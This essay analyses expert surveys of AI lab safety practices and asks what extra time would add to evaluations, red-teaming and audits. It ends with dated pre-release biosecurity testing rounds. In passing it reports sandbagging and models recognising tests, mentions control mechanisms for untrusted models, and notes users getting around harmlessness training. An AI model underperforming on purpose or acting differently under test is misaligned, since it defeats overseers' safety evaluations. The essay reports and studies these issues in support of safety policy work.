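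Respondents also did not have to give anything up. The first evaluator asks whether they would still support red-teaming or audits that significantly delayed a product's release. That is very close to asking whether they want a slowdown, and a person could support all 50 practices without having considered it. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, used an alternative called a policy Delphi, in which researchers question a panel in several rounds to bring out its disagreements. Its 29 experts rated how feasible proposals were as well as how desirable, and they explained their answers. They could call an idea excellent but unworkable, whereas experts in the 2023 survey could only agree, disagree or choose an answer in between.

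The answer format may have inflated agreement too. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, note that more than five decades of research have documented the bias. The usual remedy is to ask about the quantity itself, for example how important red-teaming is, from "not at all" to "extremely", rather than whether the respondent agrees that it is important. The American National Election Study adopted this format, but *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) points out that there is little evidence that it improves the data. We therefore can't assume that better response options alone would have lowered the 98 percent very much.

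The 2023 survey had little protection against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Every statement recommended more caution, oversight or openness, so respondents with this tendency would always appear to favour safety. The survey included no bad proposals, such as keeping all test results secret, to check how readily respondents would agree with them. Respondents did not agree with everything, however. About a quarter answered "I don't know" on enterprise risk management, and 29 percent were neutral on whether labs should notify each other before deployment.

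Schuett and colleagues conclude that labs need to improve their risk management, but one evaluator could not see how that follows from the survey results. The survey alone cannot establish it. The team also based the conclusion on a search of public information, which turned up no chief risk officer, board risk committee or internal audit team at the labs. A claim about the value of extra time likewise needs evidence about what labs have yet to do and how long it would take, as well as expert agreement.

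### Shared opinions

Even a perfectly chosen panel provides less evidence than its size suggests if its members got their opinions from each other. *When is consensus knowledge based?* (Miller, 2013) discusses Alvin Goldman's example of a hundred people who blindly follow a guru. Their agreement provides no more evidence than the guru's own opinion. On Goldman's account, another expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. To meet this condition, the expert must form the belief at least partly independently, and thinking critically about someone else's argument counts as partial independence.

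AI governance is a small field whose members read much of the same work. Schuett and colleagues also ran a workshop alongside the survey, three days before it closed, where members' views could converge further. The team reminded attendees at the workshop to fill in the survey, so some may have answered soon after talking with their peers.

A formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this could matter. Suppose each of n experts makes a judgment with the same amount of random error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r) times what it would be if the errors were independent. The group is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent experts:

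effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 51 experts and a correlation of 0.1, this is 51/6, or 8.5. The table shows other cases, including all 92 invitees answering and an imaginary survey of 1,000 experts.

| Correlation (r) | 51 experts | 92 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 92 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 34 | 48 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

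At a correlation of 0.1, no survey of this community could provide more evidence than ten independent opinions, however many people answered. Learning more would require asking people with different training and sources of information.

Reducing the effective sample size to 8.5 leaves the share of surveyed experts who support red-teaming at 98 percent, but increases the uncertainty around it. As a rough guide, entering 8.5 in the Wilson formula instead of 51 lowers the bottom of the range from 90 to about 66 percent. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. We can't learn the true correlation from the survey, because experts' answers would look the same whether they shared a mistake or an insight.

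Miller also thinks Goldman discounts dependent opinions too heavily. A large group whose members divide the work and rely on each other's results can know more than the same people working alone. An expert who endorsed dangerous-capability evaluations because a trusted colleague had run one on GPT-4 was not thinking independently, but may have been better informed as a result. The formula treats this kind of reliance like following a guru, so it can overstate how much evidence is lost.

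Goldman's test suggests that the number of experts matters less than how often they would endorse a practice that does not work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert endorses a useful practice 98 percent of the time and a useless but sensible-sounding one 90 percent of the time. If the experts are independent, getting 50 endorsements out of 51 is about 14 times as likely when the practice is useful. Someone who began with even odds should then be 93 percent confident that it is useful. If the 51 opinions provide only as much evidence as 8.5 independent ones, the factor shrinks to about 1.6 and the confidence to 61 percent.

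If the experts would endorse a useless practice only half the time, even 8.5 opinions would favour usefulness by a factor of about 160. Agreement among a few experts who readily reject bad ideas is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among many who seldom reject anything that sounds safe. Without decoys, nobody can tell which group the 2023 respondents more closely resemble.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

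Miller argues that someone who cannot check a claim directly may infer its truth from expert agreement only if shared knowledge explains the agreement better than other explanations do. The experts may be right by luck, like a person who reads the correct time from a broken watch. A shared prejudice or one-sided evidence may have misled them all. Or they may be hiding their disagreements. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report that concealed major disagreements about safe levels of radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject.

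A united front is the least likely of these explanations for the 2023 survey, because people answered anonymously and individually, so nobody had to defend a common position. Shared bias is harder to exclude. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues that bias becomes an implausible explanation when a large and varied group agrees without coercion, because different people's biases should lead them to different conclusions.

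Miller replies that biases sometimes line up, and gives the example of the medical consensus that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the theory that bacteria were responsible. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies had little reason to promote a one-time cure when they could sell antacids for life. These influences were largely unrelated, but they all supported the same mistake for about thirty years.

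A similar coalition could form behind safety testing. People with quite different fears about AI could accept the survey's wording, a lab may prefer tests to limits on what it builds, and a nonprofit may hope to run the tests. All of them could agree without knowing whether the tests detect what they are meant to. Near-unanimity can also arise without much coordination. If each of 51 people independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing, for whatever reason, at least 50 of them would agree about 27 percent of the time.

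Miller sets three conditions to exclude luck and bias, and a consensus can meet each one to varying degrees. The experts must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their key terms, a condition he calls social calibration. Different kinds of evidence must appear to support the claim. The group must also be socially diverse.

The sample does worst on social calibration. Schuett and colleagues defined "AGI" and "AGI labs" for the respondents, but not how thorough an audit or an evaluation had to be. Participants in their workshop listed the lack of agreed definitions among the obstacles to best practices. Miller describes a comparable case. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, countries could all sign a document partly because terms such as "family planning" were left open to interpretation. One analyst called the result a "functional consensus", which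 lets people act as if they agreed. That description fits the 2023 results fairly well, and it suggests why Schuett and colleagues could reasonably call abstraction a feature, since a functional consensus is often enough to get a standards committee started.

The survey provides little information about the second condition because it did not collect respondents' reasons. The evidence behind the practices must have varied a great deal. Experts who endorsed protection against espionage could draw on decades of experience with ordinary computer systems, while those who endorsed dangerous-capability evaluations had only a few recent trials to go on. Both practices got about the same support, so similar levels of agreement can rest on very different amounts of evidence.

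Miller illustrates the diversity condition with a thought experiment in which many different studies find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but tobacco companies turn out to have funded all of them. The evidence looks varied, but a single interest may have produced it. Commercial interest cannot fully explain the agreement in the 2023 sample, because about half the respondents worked outside the labs, and their answers about testing were practically the same as those of lab staff. But the sample was less diverse in a way that probably matters more here, since nearly everyone had been chosen for expertise in making advanced AI safe. Surveying people who doubt that the field's concerns are well founded would have been a harder test.

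Not all philosophers accept that diversity is necessary. In a later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller reports Jacob Stegenga's view that rigorous methods for weighing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with them. The survey also fails Stegenga's standard, because it involved no procedure for weighing evidence. Miller also cites John Beatty's point that a scientific consensus may show only that researchers trust each other's results, without anyone having tested the theory rigorously.

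How much these failings matter depends on what one wants to infer from the agreement. People of almost any background could see, without much specialised knowledge, good reasons for a lab to look for dangerous abilities before it releases a powerful model, so agreement on this point probably does reflect knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that the available evaluations would find those abilities.

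### The order of the items

If the format and the choice of respondents raised agreement by about the same amount on every item, the order of the items could still be informative. The differences between items are too large to be noise. Agreement averaged 88.6 percent on the 30 compulsory statements. If every statement had been equally appealing and people had answered independently, each statement would have had about a one in 60 chance of getting agreement from at least 50 of 51 respondents. The expected number of such statements among the 30 would then be less than one, but there were seven.

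The wide gaps in the ranking are more reliable than the narrow ones. Mean agreement was 0.72 higher for dangerous-capability evaluations than for gradual scaling, a difference about five times its standard error if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. Both statements were abstract and recommended caution, so a general habit of agreeing with safety measures cannot explain why respondents preferred the first. A different group of experts might still rank the two differently, since a shared background can also shape preferences between measures.

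Small gaps in agreement mean much less. For instance, the gap between risk assessment before deployment and red-teaming is within the range of chance. More than 80 percent of respondents strongly agreed with each, and anyone who thought one was far more important could not show it, because "strongly agree" was the highest option. Wording also affected some positions. The statement about releasing models only through an interface that the lab controls said that labs "should strongly consider" it, and Schuett and colleagues think it might have scored lower with a plain "should".

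Even a reliable ranking would order the practices by how readily experts endorse them, which may depend partly on how little each practice demands. For example, incident response plans ranked well above intelligence-grade security, although intelligence-grade security would be a much larger project and would benefit far more from extra time.

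## Later surveys on effectiveness and tractability

The experts surveyed in 2023 could endorse a practice without judging whether it would work or what it would take to carry out. Two later surveys covered these questions. In one, experts judged whether 27 measures would reduce particular risks. In the other, researchers rated technical problems by how much they matter and how far $10 million would advance them in two years. Respondents in both surveys agreed less than the 2023 experts, who were nearly unanimous. The second survey comes closer to measuring what extra time could achieve, though it doesn't separate the effect of time from that of money.

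### Whether the measures would reduce risk

For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) invited 303 experts to judge measures that developers of the largest AI models could take. Seventy-six completed the survey, and another 29 started it but did not finish. The sample was purposive, as in 2023, but only six respondents worked in industry, whereas about half of the 2023 respondents worked at frontier labs. Twenty-nine specialised in AI safety, and the others in critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

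Respondents said how far they agreed that each measure "would effectively reduce" four risks taken from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The risks were disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, CBRN and other serious threats to public health, and harmful bias. They were told to assume that the law required the measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it.

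Depending on the risk, 62 to 87 percent of respondents agreed that third-party audits before deployment would work. For risk assessments before deployment, which were defined to include dangerous-capability evaluations, the range was 70 to 86 percent. Agreement was highest for incident reporting and the sharing of security information, at 70 to 91 percent. These are large majorities, but they are smaller than the 98 percent of respondents in 2023 who wanted labs to commission audits and assess risks.

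Splitting risk into four kinds explains part of the drop. An expert may expect an audit to catch a model that helps design a pathogen but to miss a slow effect on elections. Several respondents wrote that assessments before deployment suit concrete dangers, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, better than diffuse ones. In 2023 each respondent could think of whichever danger made a practice look most useful, so the highest of the four figures is probably the fairest one to compare with the 2023 result.

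For audits, that comparison is 87 percent against 98 percent. If both panels had been random samples from groups that supported audits equally, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about one time in 40. But the panels weren't random samples, and differences in who took part could explain some of the gap.

The wording probably accounts for some of it too. A precaution that takes little money or effort can be worth taking even if it has only a modest chance of helping, so someone can sincerely say that labs should take it while doubting that it does much. In 2023, for example, 84.2 percent of respondents supported requiring two people to approve critical decisions. But when 15 conference attendees rated 37 measures for effectiveness in a preliminary survey by Uuk and colleagues, the same practice ranked in the bottom five. One attendee objected that two people could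 get around the rule if nobody had vetted them properly.

The instruction to assume good execution should have raised agreement, and Uuk and colleagues accept that their survey may therefore overstate what some measures would achieve in practice. But respondents do not seem to have set their doubts aside completely. One measure would require companies to halt development or deployment immediately upon reaching danger thresholds set by an outside body. Several experts doubted that companies facing competitive pressure would stop, although they had been told to assume so. Agreement that such thresholds would work ranged from 51 to 78 percent. The closest statement in 2023, that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, drew 92.2 percent agreement.

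Agreement on incident reporting fell very little. Its highest figure, 91 percent, nearly matches the 92.1 percent who said in 2023 that labs should share information about threats and security incidents. Respondents pointed to aviation, where reporting systems that include near misses have a long record. Experts may still agree when asked a harder question if they can point to success elsewhere, though one practice is weak evidence for this.

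The assumption of good execution causes a different problem for estimating the value of a slowdown. Auditors can execute an audit well only if they have the access, staff and time they need. A respondent who believed audits need a year and one who believed they need a week would therefore both have judged a completed audit. As a result, the survey provides evidence about r, the risk reduction from a unit of a practice, but not about g, the number of units that another month would add.

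The four risks also don't include the loss of human control over AI systems, which is the main reason many people want time for alignment research. A couple of respondents said that requiring labs to register large training runs might be more relevant to existential risks or laboratory accidents than to the four risks. A measure may therefore have received a low rating only because it addresses a danger the survey did not ask about.

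### Mixed answers on security

In 2023, 88.2 percent of respondents wanted labs' security to eventually match that of intelligence agencies. Uuk and colleagues asked about "advanced information security", meaning strong cybersecurity and protection against disloyal staff to keep unreleased model weights safe. They describe the answers as mixed and leave it out of their eight priority measures. Each priority measure had majority support for all four risks and appeared in more than 40 percent of respondents' lists of the ten best measures, so advanced security presumably missed at least one of these thresholds.

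The written comments help explain why. Several experts valued security as protection against state-level attackers, and one called it a "no-brainer". Another saw it as a bare minimum that would do little to advance safety. Some asked how much a thief would gain from a private model when anyone can download one nearly as capable. One noted that there was no precedent for the theft of such a model. Others said that bias usually comes from misuse of legitimately obtained models, and that weaker public models are good enough for spreading misinformation.

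Nearly all of these doubts are about whether theft is an important route to harm, not whether security prevents theft. An expert could rate security as useless against bias and still consider it essential against biological weapons.

Under the condition of robust value, the four risks do not count as rival worldviews, because a person can worry about all of them at once. A measure that reduces one risk and leaves the other three unchanged still reduces total risk for that person. Security would fail the condition only on a worldview in which stolen weights do no harm. The comments about freely available models suggest that theft may matter less, but they do not come close to showing that it is harmless, and the argument weakens as the gap between private and public models grows.

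### Choosing ten measures out of 27

Respondents also had to pick the ten measures that would reduce risk most effectively in combination. They therefore had to leave some measures out, which the 2023 survey did not require. Almost two-thirds included third-party audits, more than picked any other measure.

Passing the 40 percent threshold for a priority measure is weaker evidence of agreement. If respondents had picked ten of the 27 measures at random, each measure would have appeared on an average of 37 percent of the lists (10/27). With 76 respondents, chance alone would often push a measure past 40 percent. Audits appeared on far more lists than chance would explain, but measures just over the threshold did not.

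The exercise also treated all measures as if they required the same resources. A whistleblower protection policy took up one of the ten places, as did securing model weights against foreign governments. The lists therefore provide little guidance on how a lab should use an extra six months.

The preliminary survey had included a measure much closer to a slowdown, but the final list of 27 omitted it. Under this measure, labs would not deploy models far more capable than existing ones, which implied raising training compute by, for example, no more than threefold at a time. When respondents could suggest their own measures, however, some proposed a compulsory delay between training a model and releasing it, and some proposed blackout periods coordinated across organisations. Others said that, in choosing their ten measures, they favoured ones that slow the arrival of powerful capabilities in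 society. There are no counts for these comments, so it is unclear how many experts on the panel wanted delay.

Respondents could mark a measure as "not feasible" if they thought the science behind it was too immature for robust use, and no more than 9 percent did so for any one measure. For audits the figure was about 2 percent. Taken at face value, these results suggest that labs could begin audits now and that immature science is not what holds them back, but they count everyone who did not tick the box as considering the measure feasible. Respondents' comments were more cautious. Several said that auditors lack standard methods for evaluating many of the risks, so a company might be able to commission an audit now and still get unreliable findings.

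### Importance and tractability

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about the research behind the practices. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published on the topics, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey divided AI reliability and security into 105 research areas. Respondents rated only the areas they knew, completing 546 assessments, or about five per area.

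Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in additional targeted investment over the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

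O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise score" with a maximum of 25. The table below gives both averages for 14 areas.

| Research area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability | People rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN evaluations | Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Cyber evaluations | Testing whether models help with cyberattacks | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
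| Latent capabilities | Finding abilities that ordinary tests miss or that models hide | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Evaluation methodology | Designing better measures and test procedures | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Access control | Restricting and checking every route to a model's weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |
| Supply-chain integrity | Verifying the origin of hardware, software and model components | 4.57 | 3.00 | 6–7 |
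| Weight security | Encrypting weights and managing the keys | 4.50 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Data-centre security | Preventing theft and sabotage on site | 4.14 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to report what it knows, even if training rewards another answer | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Debate | Having models criticise each other's reasoning for a human judge | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Model organisms | Studying misalignment in deliberately simplified models | 4.07 | 3.86 | 14 |
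| Validating interpretability | Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable and useful | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Mechanisms of reasoning | Explaining how language models reason, and where they fail | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | Tracing which internal components do what | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

The first four areas concern testing. Respondents thought all four were important and that $10 million would achieve a lot in each. They considered access control at least as important as CBRN evaluations but rated its tractability at 2.75, compared with 4.33 for CBRN evaluations. The same was true of supply-chain integrity and eliciting latent knowledge, which were also rated as important but less tractable. Six of the ten largest gaps between importance and tractability were in cybersecurity or infrastructure security.

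Many of these averages are based on ratings from three to nine people. Only three people rated the tractability of CBRN evaluations, and a fourth rating of 2 would have lowered the average from 4.33 to 3.75. The seven tractability scores for data-centre security had a variance of 2.29, which gives their average a standard error of about 0.57. This is too imprecise to say with confidence that experts consider data-centre security harder than CBRN evaluations. The general pattern is more credible than any single figure because it recurs across areas with different raters, although some people probably rated several areas in the same category.

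The best-supported result concerns latent capabilities. Sixteen people rated this area, more than any other, and they largely agreed. It includes sandbagging, in which models deliberately do badly on tests. The 2023 panel wanted labs to run dangerous-capability evaluations, and the sixteen raters thought these could miss important abilities and that a fairly small investment would help. One rater cautioned that finding capabilities that researchers already suspect may be much easier than finding those nobody has thought of.

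The ranking omits auditing mechanisms, which were among 29 areas that O'Brien and colleagues excluded for having two or fewer ratings on either question. Auditing, the most popular measure in the survey by Uuk and colleagues, therefore has no tractability rating.

### What low tractability means for a slowdown

Tractability here measures the value of an extra $10 million within a fixed period of two years. It does not measure the value of a longer period, which the case for a slowdown depends on.

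High tractability can weaken the case for delay. If $10 million would greatly improve CBRN evaluations in two years, a funder could buy that improvement without a slowdown. Of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities, five volunteered that the main bottleneck was money to hire the best people. A slowdown could still help if dangerous models would otherwise arrive within those two years. It would also give evaluators a chance to catch up if each new generation of models makes their tests obsolete.

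Low tractability has at least three possible causes, and extra time has a different value under each.

The problem may need more money. Suppose a security programme costs $100 million and funders provide $20 million a year. An extra $10 million would not change much, so an expert could reasonably give the programme a low score. A one-year delay would allow another $20 million of work, but for this kind of problem an extra $20 million in funding is a better solution, because it would allow the same work without requiring any lab to stop training.

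The problem may need more years. Some engineering work has to happen in sequence, and a larger budget can shorten it only so far. An expert would give such a project a low score too, because two years is not enough, but a delay could help where more money would not. If a project takes four years and the models it must protect will arrive in three, delaying the models by a year would let the protection be ready in time.

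Or the problem may need an idea that nobody has. Suppose researchers have a probability q of finding the idea in any given year, and that each year is independent of the others. Their chance of having it within t years is 1 − (1 − q)^t. One more year then adds

q × (1 − q)^t

to that chance. With four years available already, an extra year adds about 4 percentage points if q is 5 percent, 8 points if q is 20 percent, and 1.5 points if q is 60 percent. Extra time does the most for problems of middling difficulty, because researchers will probably solve the easy ones anyway and probably won't solve the hardest ones even with the extra year. In this simple model the gain is largest when q equals 1/(t + 1), which is 20 percent for four years.

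Respondents did not say which cause they had in mind. O'Brien and colleagues think the important but less tractable problems probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and they recommend investing more than $10 million over two to five years in areas such as supply-chain security. That is plausible for security engineering, where much of the difficulty is in implementing complicated systems. It is less clearly right for eliciting latent knowledge, where there may not yet be a method that works. The same score of about 3 can describe an engineering project or an unsolved scientific problem, and a delay would not necessarily help both equally.

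A fourth possibility is that labs already spend so much on a problem that another $10 million would make little difference. Training models on feedback from other AI systems, which labs already do, scored only 2.80 for tractability.

### Alignment research and interpretability

O'Brien and colleagues asked detailed questions about alignment and interpretability. The ratings vary so much within each field that an overall verdict would be misleading.

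Five areas deal with ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. They average about 3.6 for importance and 3.3 for tractability, both lower than the averages for the four testing areas in the table. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to alignment research, because the survey defined many of the evaluation areas by a danger, such as cyberattacks, and these alignment areas by a method, such as debate. A researcher who considers alignment the most important problem in the field could still doubt that debate will solve it, and so give debate a moderate score.

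Respondents were more optimistic about studying misalignment through model organisms, which 14 people rated at 4.07 and 3.86. Tractability was rated even higher, at 4.25, by the four people who assessed control mechanisms for models that developers cannot trust. These mechanisms try to keep a model from causing harm even if alignment has failed. Containing a model would understandably look easier than changing its goals, though people who expect controls to fail against superhuman systems would put less weight on this result.

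"Alignment" may also mean different things to the people who support it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers several technical ideals that can conflict. It cites earlier work finding that researchers focused on preventing an AI takeover and those focused on making AI socially judicious mostly cite their own group. The paper does not use survey data and acknowledges the objection that its claims need an empirical basis. Still, if the argument is right, the 96.1 percent who wanted labs to use state-of-the-art alignment techniques in 2023 may not have agreed on what an extra year of alignment research should include.

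In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, the measure closest to alignment was harmlessness training, which uses feedback to teach models to avoid unsafe behaviour. Experts thought it useful in everyday interactions, but several said determined users could get around it. Some suspected that it changes a model's behaviour only superficially and leaves its underlying capabilities in place. This criticism applies to one particular technique, and someone who accepts it might want more time for alignment research because current methods are weak.

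Ratings for interpretability are even more uneven. Validating and applying interpretability methods scored 4.38 for importance and 4.00 for tractability, and the raters mostly agreed. Feature and circuit analysis, which resembles the popular image of opening up a model to see how it works, scored only 3.43 and 3.17. The seven people who rated its importance disagreed widely. The published average and variance imply that at least two strongly agreed that it would significantly reduce severe harm and at least one strongly disagreed.

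Three people gave the highest possible importance score to explaining how language models reason, but its tractability score was only 3.50. By the definition above, extra time for this kind of work could be very valuable or nearly worthless, depending on whether researchers already have methods that will eventually succeed.

More recent reviews do not settle how effective or tractable interpretability research is. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), which surveys interpretability research for AI safety, finds that researchers pursue distinct approaches and that it is still unclear what counts as a successful result. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes barriers that keep the field from having a sustained practical impact. It nonetheless argues that without interpretability, nobody can fully establish that a model is aligned, because alignment concerns what the model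 is optimising for. If that is true, interpretability has a high total value, but the ratings above leave it uncertain how much value additional time for the research would add.

### Panels and statements since 2025

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put the 2023 questions to a new panel, even though labs, models and tests have changed a great deal since GPT-4. Survey data therefore don't show whether experts still agree as strongly about audits or red-teaming, or whether the evidence that models can recognise tests has lowered their confidence in evaluations.

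Recent panels have studied other subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 international experts, covers which risks deserve priority. A ranking of risks could help with step four of the inference by showing which dangers any use of the extra time needs to address, but it could not replace a rating of the practices.

Assessments of the evidence have become more cautious than the 2023 percentages might suggest. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published in November of that year, states that the number of companies with frontier safety frameworks had more than doubled. It also calls the overall effectiveness of safeguards uncertain and notes "significant disagreement" about whether current approaches are sufficient. Companies can adopt more of the recommended practices while experts remain unsure how much those practices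 improve safety.

In May 2026 more than 100 researchers, officials and company employees from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The organisers circulated a draft, drew on existing research agendas and revised the text after several rounds of comments. The resulting statement was negotiated, so it has no percentages to compare with the surveys. Participants who cared little about a topic had no strong reason to object to it, and an idea that one delegation firmly opposed might never have reached the final text. A topic's inclusion therefore shows that it was broadly acceptable, but not how many people thought it urgent.

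On the other hand, participants had time to read and dispute the wording, unlike most respondents in 2023. The group was also more varied. It included people from Chinese companies and research institutes as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it comes closer to the social diversity that Miller requires of a consensus.

The Singapore priorities overlap considerably with the areas that scored well in 2025. The priorities include harder tests of cyber capabilities, studies of how much models help people trying to make biological weapons, and evaluations that still work when a model knows it is being tested. The participants described AI evaluation as an immature field. That description fits the high importance and tractability scores for evaluation research better than it fits the near-universal view in the 2024 survey that audits are already feasible.

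But the participants also said that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to adopt them. For image-based sexual abuse, they judged the science comparatively mature and named standardisation and adoption as the main constraints. Extra research time would do little about such failures, because preventing them depends on companies deciding to use methods that already exist. The statement's emphasis on adoption is notable because a statement meant to set research priorities would normally emphasise the need for research.

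### The same practices in three surveys

The table below shows the three surveys side by side. The columns measure different things, so a drop from left to right does not mean experts changed their minds. The middle column gives the range across the four risks, and the last gives the importance and tractability scores of the most closely related research.

| Practice | Labs should do it (2023 survey) | It would reduce risk (Uuk and colleagues) | Importance / tractability (O'Brien and colleagues) |
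|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98.0% | 70–86% | No direct equivalent |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 98.0% | Part of risk assessment | CBRN 4.67 / 4.33; cyber 4.50 / 4.25 |
| Third-party audits | 98.0% | 62–87% | Too few ratings |
| Red-teaming | 98.0% | 63–83% for outside assessment of a lab's tests | No direct equivalent |
| Sharing incident information | 92.1% | 70–91% | No direct equivalent |
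| Stopping at a danger threshold | 92.2% | 51–78% | No direct equivalent |
| Staged deployment | 92.2% | Not among the eight priorities | No direct equivalent |
| Strong security for models | 88.2% | Mixed; not among the eight priorities | Access control 4.75 / 2.75; supply chain 4.57 / 3.00 |
| Alignment techniques | 96.1% | Harmlessness training not among the eight priorities | Debate 4.10 / 3.50; model organisms 4.07 / 3.86 |
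| Interpretability | Not asked | Not asked | Validation 4.38 / 4.00; circuits 3.43 / 3.17 |

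## What extra time adds to evaluations, red-teaming and audits

Experts rate research on dangerous-capability evaluations as important and expect modest funding to advance it. Whether testing would also gain from a slowdown depends on what makes it slow. Sometimes a lab has given the testers only a few days. In other cases the work itself takes time, because living cells have to grow or someone has to make a repair before anyone can test it.

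### One round of testing

A round of testing before release starts when testers get a model and ends when the lab decides what to do with it. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, labs typically assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate, and outsiders can help with both. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, has described its work on OpenAI's models in enough detail to show what happens during a round.

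To begin the round, SecureBio asks the lab for a version of the model as close as possible to the one it will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. Testers need the unprotected version because a refusal hides whether the model could answer, and a determined criminal may get around the refusal. Testers can do little to get access sooner, since they have to wait until the lab has a nearly finished model and agrees to share it.

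Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model may fail at a task only because it had poor instructions or lacked the right software, so testers try several combinations before concluding that it can't do the task. More staff can try more combinations at once, but testers also use each failure to decide what to try next.

In the main tests in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model answered four sets of hard questions about biology and laboratory work and attempted three sets of longer tasks that required planning, coding and specialised software. In one of those three sets, it had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and it recovered 82 percent of the originals' performance on average. Computers do most of this testing, so a bigger budget can speed it up.

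Expert review depends more on people. SecureBio's specialists in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics questioned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards by hand. They found that it meaningfully helped experts with tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses, but its judgement was limited enough that people still had to guide it. More reviewers could divide up such work, but qualified people are scarce. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

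The last two stages are fixing what the testers found and testing again. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives dates for a round of testing that included both. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. An early version, running without the separate filters that screen biological requests, rarely refused to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. SecureBio received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

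The preliminary findings took four days of a 22-day round. If SecureBio had doubled its staff and produced them in two days, the round might have been only two days shorter. The flaw was less alarming than it sounds, because every version with full safeguards refused the task from the start, and the repair strengthened a second layer of protection.

The table gives an approximate division between what resources can speed up and what they can't.

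| Stage | What more staff or money can do | What still takes calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Very little | Waiting for a near-final model and the lab's permission |
| Elicitation | Try several arrangements at once | Learning from each attempt |
| Running tests | Run automated tests in parallel | Long tasks, and experiments with people or living cells |
| Expert review | Divide the work among more experts | Finding qualified people |
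| Fixing | Assign more engineers | Retraining the model or its filters |
| Retesting | Run automated tests in parallel | Waiting for the fix |

### How long testers get

Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with the model, but SecureBio got four and narrowed its assessment to fit. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects the problem to get worse.

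The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance." Automation is a reasonable answer for tests that computers run, but it helps less with expert review and can't retest a fix that engineers haven't made yet.

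By 2026 the US government was also asking for time. In an order of 2 June, it asked developers to voluntarily give it access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes that period as down from 90 days. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group first because the government had asked for time for safety evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. After that limited release, SecureBio tested the model's biological safeguards and found that it refused 66 percent of high-risk requests, whereas the best models refuse more than 90 percent. The staged release therefore left time to find a weakness before everyone had access.

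That autumn, SecureBio had 15 weekdays between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report, nearly four times as many as it had for GPT-6 Astra but still fewer than 20.

For GPT-6 Astra, the shortfall against AEF-1 was 16 business days, or a little over three weeks. OpenAI could have closed it by releasing the model three weeks later or, if a near-final version existed, by sharing that version three weeks sooner. This supports a short delay for each release but is a weak argument for stopping for six months or a year.

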